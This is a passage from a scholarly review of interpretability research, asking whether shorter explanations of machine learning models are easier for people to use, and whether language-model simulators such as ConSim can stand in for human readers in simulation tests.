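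The minimum in Scorzato's definition also covers only languages that people can conceive. Scorzato says there is "no doubt" that the result depends strongly on this set, but considers this a limit of current knowledge rather than a bias. In practice, researchers have to estimate the minimum from the way scientists normally state the theory. Scorzato (2016), in *Science and Illusions*, defends this by arguing that a radically new language can hardly ever shorten a realistic theory without making its connection to measurable quantities more cumbersome. This argument is plausible for physics, where generations of scientists have tried to simplify the standard formulations, but weaker for explanations of neural networks, whose vocabulary is much newer.

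### Cats, dogs and human eyesight

Scorzato has since extended the argument to neural networks in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024). Suppose a network classifies pictures as cats or dogs. Let ξ₀ be a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the network will answer "cat" and high when it will answer "dog". The network's last layer essentially computes this number. An explanation could then be one rule with one parameter: the answer is "cat" if ξ₀ is below ½ and "dog" otherwise.

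To exclude this explanation, Scorzato uses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to reverse the network's answer. A measurable quantity should not jump from almost certainly "cat" to almost certainly "dog" when the picture looks the same. On this view ξ₀ is not measurable, and the best available estimate of the network's complexity comes from its standard description, with all its parameters. As with the billiard, Scorzato does not claim to have proved that no formulation is both short and measurable.

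This version brings people into the definition, because "human sensitivity" sets how precisely anyone can observe a pixel's colour. But a computer can read the pixel values exactly and calculate ξ₀ by running the network, so ξ₀ would be measurable for a program that checks explanations. Scorzato concludes that interpretability, defined this way, does not depend on the skills of individual people. That may be right, but interpretability still depends on what people in general can see.

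A better objection to measuring ξ₀ with a computer is that the network itself serves as the measuring instrument. Scorzato holds that if a feature is just the output of a network's last layer, the network still counts among the assumptions. In the earlier account of electromagnetism, however, a physicist can treat the reading of an electric field meter as basic without describing how the meter works. If the assumptions can leave out the meter, there has to be some reason for them to include the network. Familiarity is one possible reason, but it depends on the user.

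Scorzato raises a similar difficulty for the view that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. If the user may use any tool, a second copy of the network gives perfect predictions, so every network is interpretable. If no tools are allowed, most of modern science is uninterpretable, because even experts need computers to work out its predictions. Researchers can avoid this in simulation tests by stating which tools the user may use and how much time they have. Anyone measuring conciseness similarly needs to state which concepts and instruments don't count toward an explanation's length.

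### Agreeing on a language

Supporters of conciseness can publicly agree on a reference language instead of searching for a measure that doesn't depend on one. They might count bits in one version of Python, or assign a fixed complexity to each parameter and connection, as Gauderis and colleagues do. Scoring would then require no test subjects, and everyone who scored the same text would get the same number. If researchers fixed the language before they saw the explanations, nobody could add a symbol to shorten a favourite theory.

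A shared language is less neutral than a shared unit such as the metre. Converting metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so it never changes which of two objects is longer, but changing the language can change which of two explanations is shorter. Researchers therefore need a reason to prefer one language to another. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) notes that there is no single language in which all scientists would agree to express their theories and compare their lengths. Choosing the simplest language would be circular, because the language is supposed to define what "simplest" means.

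One way to depend less on the choice of language is to score the explanations in several languages and accept a ranking only if it holds in all of them. This works best when one explanation consists of another plus some additions. Scorzato gives the example of alternatives to general relativity that physicists can state only by first stating Einstein's or Newton's theory and then adding terms. Similarly, the automaton with a special exception for one input is longer than the automaton alone, unless someone designs a language to hide the exception. The method yields no ranking when the order differs between reasonable languages, as it does for the dog's ear and the three pixels.

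The other way to choose a language is to ask who will use the explanation. If the number of bits is meant to reflect difficulty for people, short codes should go to concepts that people find easy, such as "green" and "ear". *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues from research on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn and process. It recommends building measures from the basic representations and operations that learners actually have. Dessalles takes this idea further by making the observer the reference machine. Both approaches require studying people to find out what the language should contain.

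Choosing the language this way makes the measure depend on the reader again, but only when researchers design it. They could test people once and then have a computer do the scoring, as with the penalty for running time. But they would have to decide which people to test. A specialist in cellular automata needs only the number 45 to identify the rule, while most readers first need to learn what an elementary automaton is. A code based on specialists would therefore make the automaton look simpler than it is for everyone else. Researchers could publish a separate code for each audience, as long as they stated which one they had used.

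Only a program will check the explanations ARC has in mind, so they do not need a language suited to people. The obvious reference language is the one the checking program accepts. Conciseness measured in that language would still be relative to a user, the program, though not to any human reader.

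## Whether shorter explanations are easier for people to use

A measure of conciseness that depends on the choice of language can still be useful. If shorter explanations are generally easier to use, researchers can count words, lines or features instead of testing people. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether they are easier by changing an explanation and recording how quickly and accurately people use it and how much they like it. The three measures often give different results. Longer explanations usually take more time, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain, and people sometimes rate them more highly.

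### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Researchers at Harvard and Google compared several ways of making an explanation more complex. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiments, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended them to more tasks.

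Both studies used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules where the reader looks for the rule that applies. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. In the first study, participants saw some facts about an alien, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Lage and colleagues kept this verification task and added forward simulation, in which participants chose the recommendation themselves, and counterfactual simulation, in which one of the facts changed.

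The researchers varied three properties of the rules:

- **Length.** There were between 2 and 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output of each.
- **New concepts.** The rules relied on between 1 and 5 of these. For example, "windy" might mean "checking the news or coughing". In half of the questions each concept had a name and a line that defined it, and in the other half the rules spelled out its meaning wherever they needed it.
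- **Repetition.** Each relevant fact appeared in the rules up to five times.

Participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 452, and Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and analysed the answers of 367. The table shows the estimated seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

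| Change to the explanation | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming and defining the concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each fact | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

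Readers took two to seven times as long on a new concept as on a repetition, and in 2019 the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have focused on reducing overlap between rules, a form of repetition. They suggest paying more attention to length and new concepts.

It is less clear whether extra concepts slow people down more than extra lines do. In the 2019 study, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 lines to 10 added only 8 or 9. In the 2018 study, the same increase in lines added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as the extra concepts did. A per-line penalty fitted to one study would be off by a factor of about three in the other.

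None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. In the medical version of the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly as the number of lines grew and rose slightly as the number of new concepts grew. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully. The instructions probably mattered too, because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed. When Lage and colleagues set a time limit in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower. An explanation that slows a patient reader by a few seconds may therefore cause a hurried reader to make mistakes.

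Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use. In the 2019 study, each new concept added about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and each line added 0.05. These ratings broadly followed response times, but Lage and colleagues note that pay, rather than understanding, may explain this, since people paid per task earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

The type of question mattered as much as the explanation. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on forward simulation, and were less accurate. The estimates also come from a select group. The analysis excluded 59% of the people recruited in 2019, nearly all because they failed the practice questions, so those who remained could already follow rules of this kind. Most of them lived in the United States or Canada.

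### Definitions that shorten the text and slow the reader

Naming a concept usually shortens an explanation. "Checking the news or coughing" is five words long, so spelling it out in two rules takes ten words. Defining it as "windy" takes six words, and using the name twice takes two more, for a total of eight. With *n* uses, spelling it out takes 5*n* words and naming it takes *n* + 6, so the saving grows with each use. The version with the definition is therefore shorter in words, and in bits under most codes, but readers were 8 to 15 seconds slower with it.

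Counting lines gives the opposite ranking, because each definition takes up its own line. The extra lines may explain part of the delay. The definitions added three lines on average, which would take 10 or 11 seconds to read at the 2018 rate per line, out of a total delay of 12 to 15 seconds. At the 2019 rate, they would account for only 3 or 4 seconds out of 8 to 13.

Readers may spend the remaining time moving between lines. A reader who sees that the alien is coughing has to find the definition, remember "windy", and search for a rule that mentions it. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions make the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help. Both research groups had predicted that named concepts would save time.

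These results do not show that definitions are generally a bad idea. Every question was about a different alien, so a participant who learned what "windy" meant used it only once. The names were also arbitrary, and familiar concepts work differently. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. They also cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

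A single length score rates a definition the same whether or not the reader already knows the concept, and however hard the concept is to learn. Gauderis and colleagues have a separate term for the effort of relating an explanation to the reader's concepts, but they do not quantify it. The alien experiments suggest that each concept adds roughly five to eight seconds, though only for arbitrary concepts that the reader uses once.

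### Counting the reader's operations

If the work of using an explanation is what slows people down, the number of steps should predict their performance better than the number of words. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* with 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

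Each participant used a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. For each model, they first worked out the yes/no output for one input. A form led them through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. They then predicted the output for a slightly altered input, with their earlier calculations still on the screen but no space to redo them.

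Slack and colleagues proposed a measure that counts the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In one of their decision trees, one input reaches its answer after 5 levels and 17 operations, and another after 10 levels and 32 operations. The tree's length is the same for both inputs, so it cannot predict which one will take the reader more work.

| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on altered input | Correct on both |
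|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

When the neural network's input was changed slightly, participants' accuracy in predicting the new output was not distinguishable from guessing, even though many had calculated the first output correctly with the help of the form.

People took longer as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. The evidence that accuracy falls as operations increase is weaker. Slack and colleagues conclude that it does, but within a single type of model they found a clear trend only for decision trees. The regressions and the networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so people may have found networks hard for some reason other than the number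 of operations. Some participants may also have misunderstood the forms, which would hide any trend.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. The automaton in the running example needs 10,000 updates, so even if this limit is far too low, few people could use it without a shortcut or a computer. An operation count would underestimate the work of using table A, because looking up a row counts as one or two operations no matter how many rows the reader has to search.

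Even for decision trees, no single count is always the right one. Slack and colleagues mention another study by Lage and others that used people's responses to decide which trees to prefer. This procedure ended up optimising different measures on different datasets, such as the number of nodes or the average path length.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best test of length alone. The experimenters changed how they presented a model while keeping its predictions almost the same. The model predicted New York City apartment prices with a weighted sum of features. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants could see the formula, while for others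 the model was a black box that showed only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model to help them. The others studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. Then, for each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. A second experiment with 750 new participants used prices closer to the American average.

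People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. The test statistics imply that their average errors were about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups' in the first experiment and 1.0 lower in the second. This large effect is strong evidence that a shorter explanation can be easier to simulate when its predictions stay the same.

The people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst at predicting the model's output, even though they could have predicted it almost perfectly by doing the arithmetic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the amount of detail overwhelmed them. The relation between length and ease of use is therefore not simple, since a short formula helped people but a long one left them worse off than having no formula.

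Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On typical apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have made better estimates by following it closely. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than those who had the eight-feature black box. The first experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

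The last apartment was a test of whether people could catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the mistaken price than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, this difference was not significant.

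Two further experiments suggest that seeing the formula probably drew people's attention away from the apartment itself. When participants estimated each price before they saw any model, those shown the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. This is a drawback of showing any formula, and the experiments do not show that a shorter one avoids it. How well people can simulate a model is therefore an unreliable guide to how well they catch its errors, at least among laypeople with a familiar subject and a simple model.

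### Which causes people count

Psychologists have mostly studied which explanations people prefer rather than which ones they can use. Tania Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation and found that people preferred explanations with fewer causes when other things were equal.

Ten years later, Pacer and Lombrozo asked in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* whether people count all the causes in an explanation or only the unexplained ones. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that the patient separately developed insomnia and a poor appetite. Another is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but only the depression is unexplained.

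Their first experiment used invented alien diseases in two arrangements. In the diamond, a first disease can cause two others, which together produce the symptoms. In the chain, the first disease can cause one other, which produces the symptoms. Participants chose the more satisfying of two explanations. One included the first disease, while in the other the alien did not have it and had developed the later disease or diseases independently. Nobody chose a third option, that the alien had none of the diseases.

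| | Diamond | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Causes with the first disease / without it | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Unexplained causes with it / without it | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Share who chose the explanation with it | 83% | 44% |

People chose the first disease by a large majority in the diamond and were about evenly divided in the chain, as expected if they count unexplained causes. If they preferred fewer causes, they would have rejected it in both arrangements. Word count does not explain their choices either, because the explanation that included the first disease was three words shorter in both arrangements, so a preference for brevity would have favoured it in the chain as well.

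This result counts against parsimony as a measure of what people prefer, but it is compatible with conciseness in bits. Suppose each disease arises by itself in one alien in 100. In an efficient code, it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to state that an alien has one such disease, and 13.3 bits to state that it has two independent ones. If the first disease always causes the other two, a reader who knows this needs only 6.6 bits for all three. In the chain, both explanations take about 6.6 bits. If the first disease caused the others only half of the time, the explanation would need one more bit. In Pacer and Lombrozo's last experiment, the preference was stronger when the first cause had a strong link to its effects, which is consistent with this account.

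However, people's preference did not depend only on probability. In the second experiment, participants saw which diseases 120 aliens had before they explained a new case. In the diamond, the fitted results imply that 69% chose the common cause when both patterns of disease had been equally frequent, and about 56% chose it when its pattern had been a third as frequent as the other. Choosing in proportion to frequency would have produced 50% and 25%. In the chain, by contrast, choices followed the frequencies. In a further experiment, committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of what they had seen.

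Pacer and Lombrozo analysed data from only 36 of 68 participants in the first experiment and 291 of 575 in the second, because the rest failed checks on whether they had understood the text. Participants also never had to use their chosen explanation to predict anything, so the results are evidence about which explanations people like, not which are easier to use.

### When people prefer more detail

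People's preference for simple explanations depends on the situation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when either one cause or two jointly sufficient causes could explain a single effect, and in another arrangement people preferred the complex explanation. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) found a stronger preference for simplicity in deterministic systems than in those that involve chance, and in physical systems than in social ones.

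Sometimes the more complex explanation is more likely to be true. *The Edge of Ockham's Razor* considers cases where causes are common and each explanation states which other causes are absent. Suppose A, B and C each occur independently with probability *p*. The chance that only A occurs is *p*(1 − *p*)², and the chance that only B and C occur is *p*²(1 − *p*). The single cause is more likely when *p* is below ½, but when *p* is 0.7, the chances are 6.3% for A alone and 14.7% for B and C. Someone who always prefers fewer causes will be wrong more often when causes are common.

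Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) summarises Lim and Oppenheimer's experiments, which described events with either one detail or three. People were generally more satisfied with more complex explanations, and complexity raised satisfaction more when the event was complex. If this is right, no fixed penalty for length can predict satisfaction, because the best length depends on what needs explaining. *Explainable agency* also describes a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people judged real explanations from Wikipedia, Reddit and a similar site. People gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer and had more causal mechanisms.

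Blom and colleagues tested these ideas on a system that reasons logically about events, for example to detect illegal fishing. Their program starts with the system's full chain of reasoning and removes one kind of information at a time to produce explanations at several levels of detail. They showed these explanations to 123 online participants and five industry experts.

People generally preferred the more complex explanations, but they did not want the low-level steps of logic. They also rated explanations lower if they included common sense or unnecessary background, and the experts did not need background that others might want. Blom and colleagues conclude that the kind of information matters more than the amount. A bit count cannot distinguish between these kinds of information unless its reference language reflects what a particular reader knows.

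People may like detail for good reason, since a complex explanation can account for more of the evidence. But their ratings don't measure how well they can use an explanation, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict success at simulation. Narayanan and colleagues, however, found that ratings fell as explanations grew longer, perhaps because their participants had to work through every rule to finish a paid task. A person who only reads an explanation of an event doesn't have to use the extra detail.

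### Entropy and what makes sense to people

Bhatt and colleagues measure the complexity of a feature attribution by its entropy because, they argue, people can process only a limited amount of information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same formula for the same reason.

In the 2025 workshop poster *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues compared the formula with people's judgements. They generated attributions for 24 versions of the language model BERT that classified sentences from film reviews. Three annotators saw pairs of attributions and judged which one in each pair gave weight to fewer words, which emphasised the words they would have paid attention to, and which was easier to make sense of.

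| Annotators' judgement | Correlation with entropy | Correlation between pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Gives weight to fewer words | −0.63 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Emphasises the right words | −0.36 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Makes sense | −0.22 | 0.23 to 0.32 |

Entropy is therefore a fair measure of whether an attribution looks concise, but it is only weakly related to whether people can make sense of it. With a correlation of −0.22, entropy accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that judgement (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The annotators also disagreed about what made sense, which limits how well any formula that ignores the reader could predict their judgements.

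A second test was more favourable to entropy. It used online posts in which people had marked the words that made them judge a post hateful. Attributions with lower entropy were closer to these marks, with an average correlation of 0.70 when Sinha and colleagues combined the annotators' marks in the strictest way. When they shuffled the marks, the average fell to 0.10, so most of the match can't be explained by both lists being short. But an explanation can match people's reasons without being faithful, and Herman objects to human tests because they reward this kind of agreement.

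The most accurate classifiers also tended to have higher-entropy attributions than the least accurate ones. Sinha and colleagues advise against optimising explanations for simplicity. This is a reasonable caution, but three annotators comparing attributions by eye are not enough to establish it, and none of them had to predict a classifier's output.

Experiments that do measure accuracy can also give misleading results for attributions. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people chose between two models using attributions, some of which were random. Random attributions contain no information, so people should have been right half of the time. They were right 49.5% of the time in the dense condition but 60.2% in the sparse one. The cause could be chance or something else about the sparse condition that helped people guess. Either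 way, a researcher who saw a ten-point gain with a real attribution method might wrongly conclude that its short explanations had informed people.

### Explanations that people read too much into

An explanation can also be so easy to understand that people take it to say more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people online. They used four kinds of explanation:

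- a description of the model's structure
- a picture of its decision surface, which shows the output for each combination of inputs
- a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would give a desired outcome
- a list of feature importances

The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, simple enough for every explanation to be accurate. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left open. For instance, a counterfactual might show that a higher income would have secured a loan. A reader may then assume that income is the most important feature, which the counterfactual does not establish.

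Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study found it easier to recognise what an explanation conveyed than what it left open. They understood feature importances and decision surfaces best, but also over-interpreted these most often. Those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The study did not vary the length of each kind of explanation, so the result applies to explanations that are easy to understand, whether or not they are short. Over-interpretation is still a problem for anyone who shortens explanations to make them easier to understand, because leaving things out gives readers more gaps to fill.

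Many simulation tests would not detect this problem. Chen and colleagues, for example, told annotators to infer only what an explanation logically implied, an instruction ordinary readers do not receive. They also left questions the explanation did not settle out of the precision score. A test could instead score such questions, offer "cannot tell" as an answer, and count a confident prediction as a mistake, so that an explanation gets a low score if its brevity leads people to guess.

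## Whether language models can stand in for human readers

If a program could take the reader's place in a simulation test, simulation would be about as easy to score as length, and the practical case for counting bits would be much weaker. Researchers have tried using both small networks trained for one particular test and general language models that read the explanation in a prompt.

### Agents trained for one test

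The older approach trains a second model, called a student or agent, to predict the outputs of the model under study. Pruthi and others proposed such an agent as a proxy for human readers in 2022. If an agent with the explanations predicts better than one without them, researchers attribute the improvement to the explanations.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other tasks. The researcher turns each question planned for a user study into a case that pairs everything a participant would see with the correct answer. The researcher then trains a network on some of these cases and tests it on the rest. In forward simulation, the correct answer is the explained model's output. In a debugging task, it is whether the model's training data contained a systematic error, such as missing values replaced with the average.

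Chen and colleagues report that when two explanations led to significantly different accuracy in these agents, people showed a similar gap. They recommend the method for choosing which explanations to include in a user study, not for replacing the study. They also warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, because the agents lack human cognitive biases.

A trained agent shows whether an explanation contains the information a task needs, but not how complex the explanation is. Suppose a researcher presents feature weights in a sensible order, and then in a scrambled order that is the same every time. With enough examples, an agent can learn to use either version, but people would find the scrambled one much harder.

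### What ConSim asks a language model to do

A language model can follow written instructions, so it does not need training for each test. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this ability to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. These explanations express a classifier's internal activity as a combination of "concepts" and show how much each concept contributes to each class. In the simpler of ConSim's two labelling schemes, a concept's label is the five words that activate it most strongly. For example, one concept in a classifier that sorts biographies by occupation was labelled "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel".

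The test has three phases:

1. **Introduction.** The language model reads a description of the task and a list of the classes. It may also see which concepts matter for each class.
2. **Learning.** It may see 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
3. **Evaluation.** It sees 20 new texts without explanations and predicts the classifier's output for each one.

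The score is the share of these predictions that match the classifier. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts. The last phase leaves out explanations because a concept such as "attorney" would give away the answer.

A language model can sort biographies by occupation without help, so it might ignore the explanation. Some experiments therefore replace the class names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon", so that the model has to work out what each label means from the examples and concepts.

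Poché and colleagues ran the test for about $7, using more than 23,000 prompts with 20 predictions each. That makes over 460,000 predictions in total, about as many as the human judgements needed to score all of Gross and colleagues' pairs of networks and proofs.

### How ConSim ranks methods

Accuracy depends on the dataset, the classifier and the prompt, so ConSim compares two methods only when everything else is the same. For each pair of methods, it calculates the share of settings in which the first scored higher. A tie counts as half a win, so 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses give a share of 60%. A share of at least 50% counts as a victory, and the method with the most victories ranks first. The ranking therefore does not show how much better one method scored than another.

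With GPT-4o-mini as the main simulator, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds the classifier's activity from concepts that can only add to one another, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders, which use a few concepts at a time from a large stock, tied for second with independent component analysis (ICA). Treating each neuron as a concept came next, followed by giving no explanation. Two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), ranked below no explanation. NMF also came first with two Gemini 1.5 models on a smaller set of experiments.

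Poché and colleagues compared the simulation ranking with rankings by eleven other metrics. Seven of these measure complexity:

- the total number of concepts
- the average number active on a text, and the share of the total this represents
- the number important enough to appear in the prompt, and the share of the total this represents
- two measures of how much the concepts overlap.

The other four measure faithfulness by how well the concepts reproduce the classifier's internal activity or its outputs. Methods that did well in simulation tended to have higher faithfulness and lower complexity. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulation captures a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, but they don't determine where on that trade-off it falls.

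These correlations give some support to counting concepts as a proxy for ease of use, at least for a language model. But they come from a handful of methods that differ in many ways besides the number of concepts, so they do not show that shortening a particular explanation would make it easier to use. The best total number of concepts was often very high, because the prompt showed only the important ones.

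Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. They also suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts when the class names were visible, because prompts with explanations then did no better than prompts without them.

### High scores with no explanation

In 2026, Poché and colleagues replicated ConSim and investigated this problem. They used six datasets and four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. They added two types of explanation, feature attributions and rationales (justifications in ordinary prose). To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each test with 50 random selections of texts. The ranking was broadly the same as before. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF scored above the baseline without explanations, and PCA and SVD were near the bottom.

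In the simplest baseline, the simulator received only the task description, the class names and the text to classify, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

To see why this is surprising, suppose the classifier is right on 10 of 20 test texts. A simulator that always gives the correct label matches the classifier on those 10, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires 14 matches. At most 10 of them can come from texts the classifier got right, so the simulator must match at least 4 of the classifier's 10 errors, or 40%.

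More generally, if the simulator matches a share *a* of the classifier's correct answers and a share *e* of its errors, then

score = (*a* + *e*) / 2

For a score of 0.7, *e* = 1.4 − *a*, so *e* is 0.4 if the simulator matches every correct answer and 0.5 if it matches 90% of them.

The simulator could not have learned about these errors from any explanation. Perhaps some texts mislead both models in the same way, as when a surgeon's biography reads like a physician's. A simulator can therefore score well by resembling the classifier, without having learned anything about it.

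On IMDB film reviews, the simulators made the opposite mistake. Given only the class names, each identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. Across all the prompts, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, because they kept giving the right answer where the classifier had been wrong. Their standard instruction was to classify each text, with no mention of another model. But when Poché and colleagues told Qwen to reproduce a classifier's output even if its own answer differed, its scores generally fell.

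### How little the explanations added

Concept explanations generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three percentage points over the matching prompt without explanations. Attributions significantly raised only Qwen's score, and rationales did not reliably help any simulator. Llama's average score was lower with every type of explanation, and four of its five declines were statistically significant.

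The other three simulators had average scores of around 0.65, so a gain of one to three points is about 3% to 9% of the possible improvement. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement by the same formula. Mayne and colleagues used different tasks, and the models being explained were newer and more capable, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

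Explanations with very different content could also get the same average score. One classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. For dentists, the sparse autoencoder's first concept included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's first concept was about professors and scholarship, and counted as evidence against that label. The autoencoder's concept looks far more useful, but the average score was 0.712 with both methods.

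The gains may have been small because the explanations told the simulators little that they did not already know, or because the simulators answered from general knowledge without using the explanations. Poché and colleagues favour the second possibility, which they call the shortcut hypothesis. Their best evidence is that explanations helped most when the task was hard to solve directly, such as telling anger from annoyance in online comments. They also found that any two types of prompt, with or without explanations, led to the same answer on 77% to 90% of texts. They note that this does not prove the explanations went unused.

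### A baseline that only names the class

Hiding the class names was meant to prevent this shortcut, but it created another. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline in which each concept is the name of a class. If the classifier outputs Class_0, the explanation is "surgeon". The simulator can then translate Class_0 back into "surgeon" and solve the task from general knowledge.

When the class names were hidden, this baseline beat every real method. On average, it scored 0.138 higher than prompts without explanations and 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder, the best real method. When the names were visible, its advantage over prompts without explanations was only 0.002, which was not significant.

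These figures imply that the sparse autoencoder's advantage over no explanation was 0.116 when the class names were hidden. Much of this could come from labels such as "Dentistry" identifying the class, rather than revealing how the classifier works. The same doubt applies to the original study, where explanations produced clear gains only when the names were hidden. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because synonyms would still identify the classes.

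The baseline is also very short, with only one name for each class. It does well on both length and simulation but contains no information about how the classifier makes decisions. Human readers would probably use the names as the language model does, so the fault is in the test's design, and replacing the language model with people would not fix it.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind whenever a test hides the class names. They also advise researchers to over-sample the explained model's errors and to choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. They recommend using several simulators, preferring the more capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. They also advise repeating the test enough times for stable estimates and reporting effect sizes as well as significance.

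None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned step by step before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Similar tasks had surely appeared in the simulators' training data, which makes shortcuts easier. No people took the same tests, so the results do not show how far the simulators' scores differ from human ones.

### A claim of agreement with people

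Researchers continue to use automated simulation. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in July 2026, includes a chapter that compares highlighting single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases in the input. The models being explained judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. The chapter reprints a 2025 paper, so it predates the replication of ConSim.

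Its simulators are trained agents rather than prompted language models. They have the same architecture as the explained model, either BERT or BART, two older and smaller language models. Sun and her co-authors train one agent on inputs with the highlights marked and another on the same inputs without them, then compare how well the two predict the explained model's outputs. Pairs of phrases gave the best results in 9 of 12 comparisons, with a gain of up to 7.9 points on F1, a measure of accuracy.

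The chapter states that human experiments are not necessary at this stage because automated simulatability "correlates strongly with human studies". It cites only Pruthi et al. (2022) for this and reports no new comparison with people. Even a strong correlation in that work would not show that the agents used in this chapter agree with people about the explanations it tests.

One reason to doubt that the agents can stand in for people is that they see the highlights during the final test, whereas ConSim removes explanations at that point. The choice of which words to highlight can be informative, although Sun and her co-authors argue that highlights add no information because they only mark words already in the input. For example, if "not" is highlighted mainly when the explained model predicts a contradiction, an agent can learn that pattern over many examples and use it to infer the prediction,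 but a person who sees only a few examples probably would not.

### How a language model differs from a human reader

A language model that used every explanation properly would still differ from a person in memory, patience and knowledge. In ConSim, the examples stay in the prompt while the model answers, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember theirs. A language model also does not get bored by a long list of rules.

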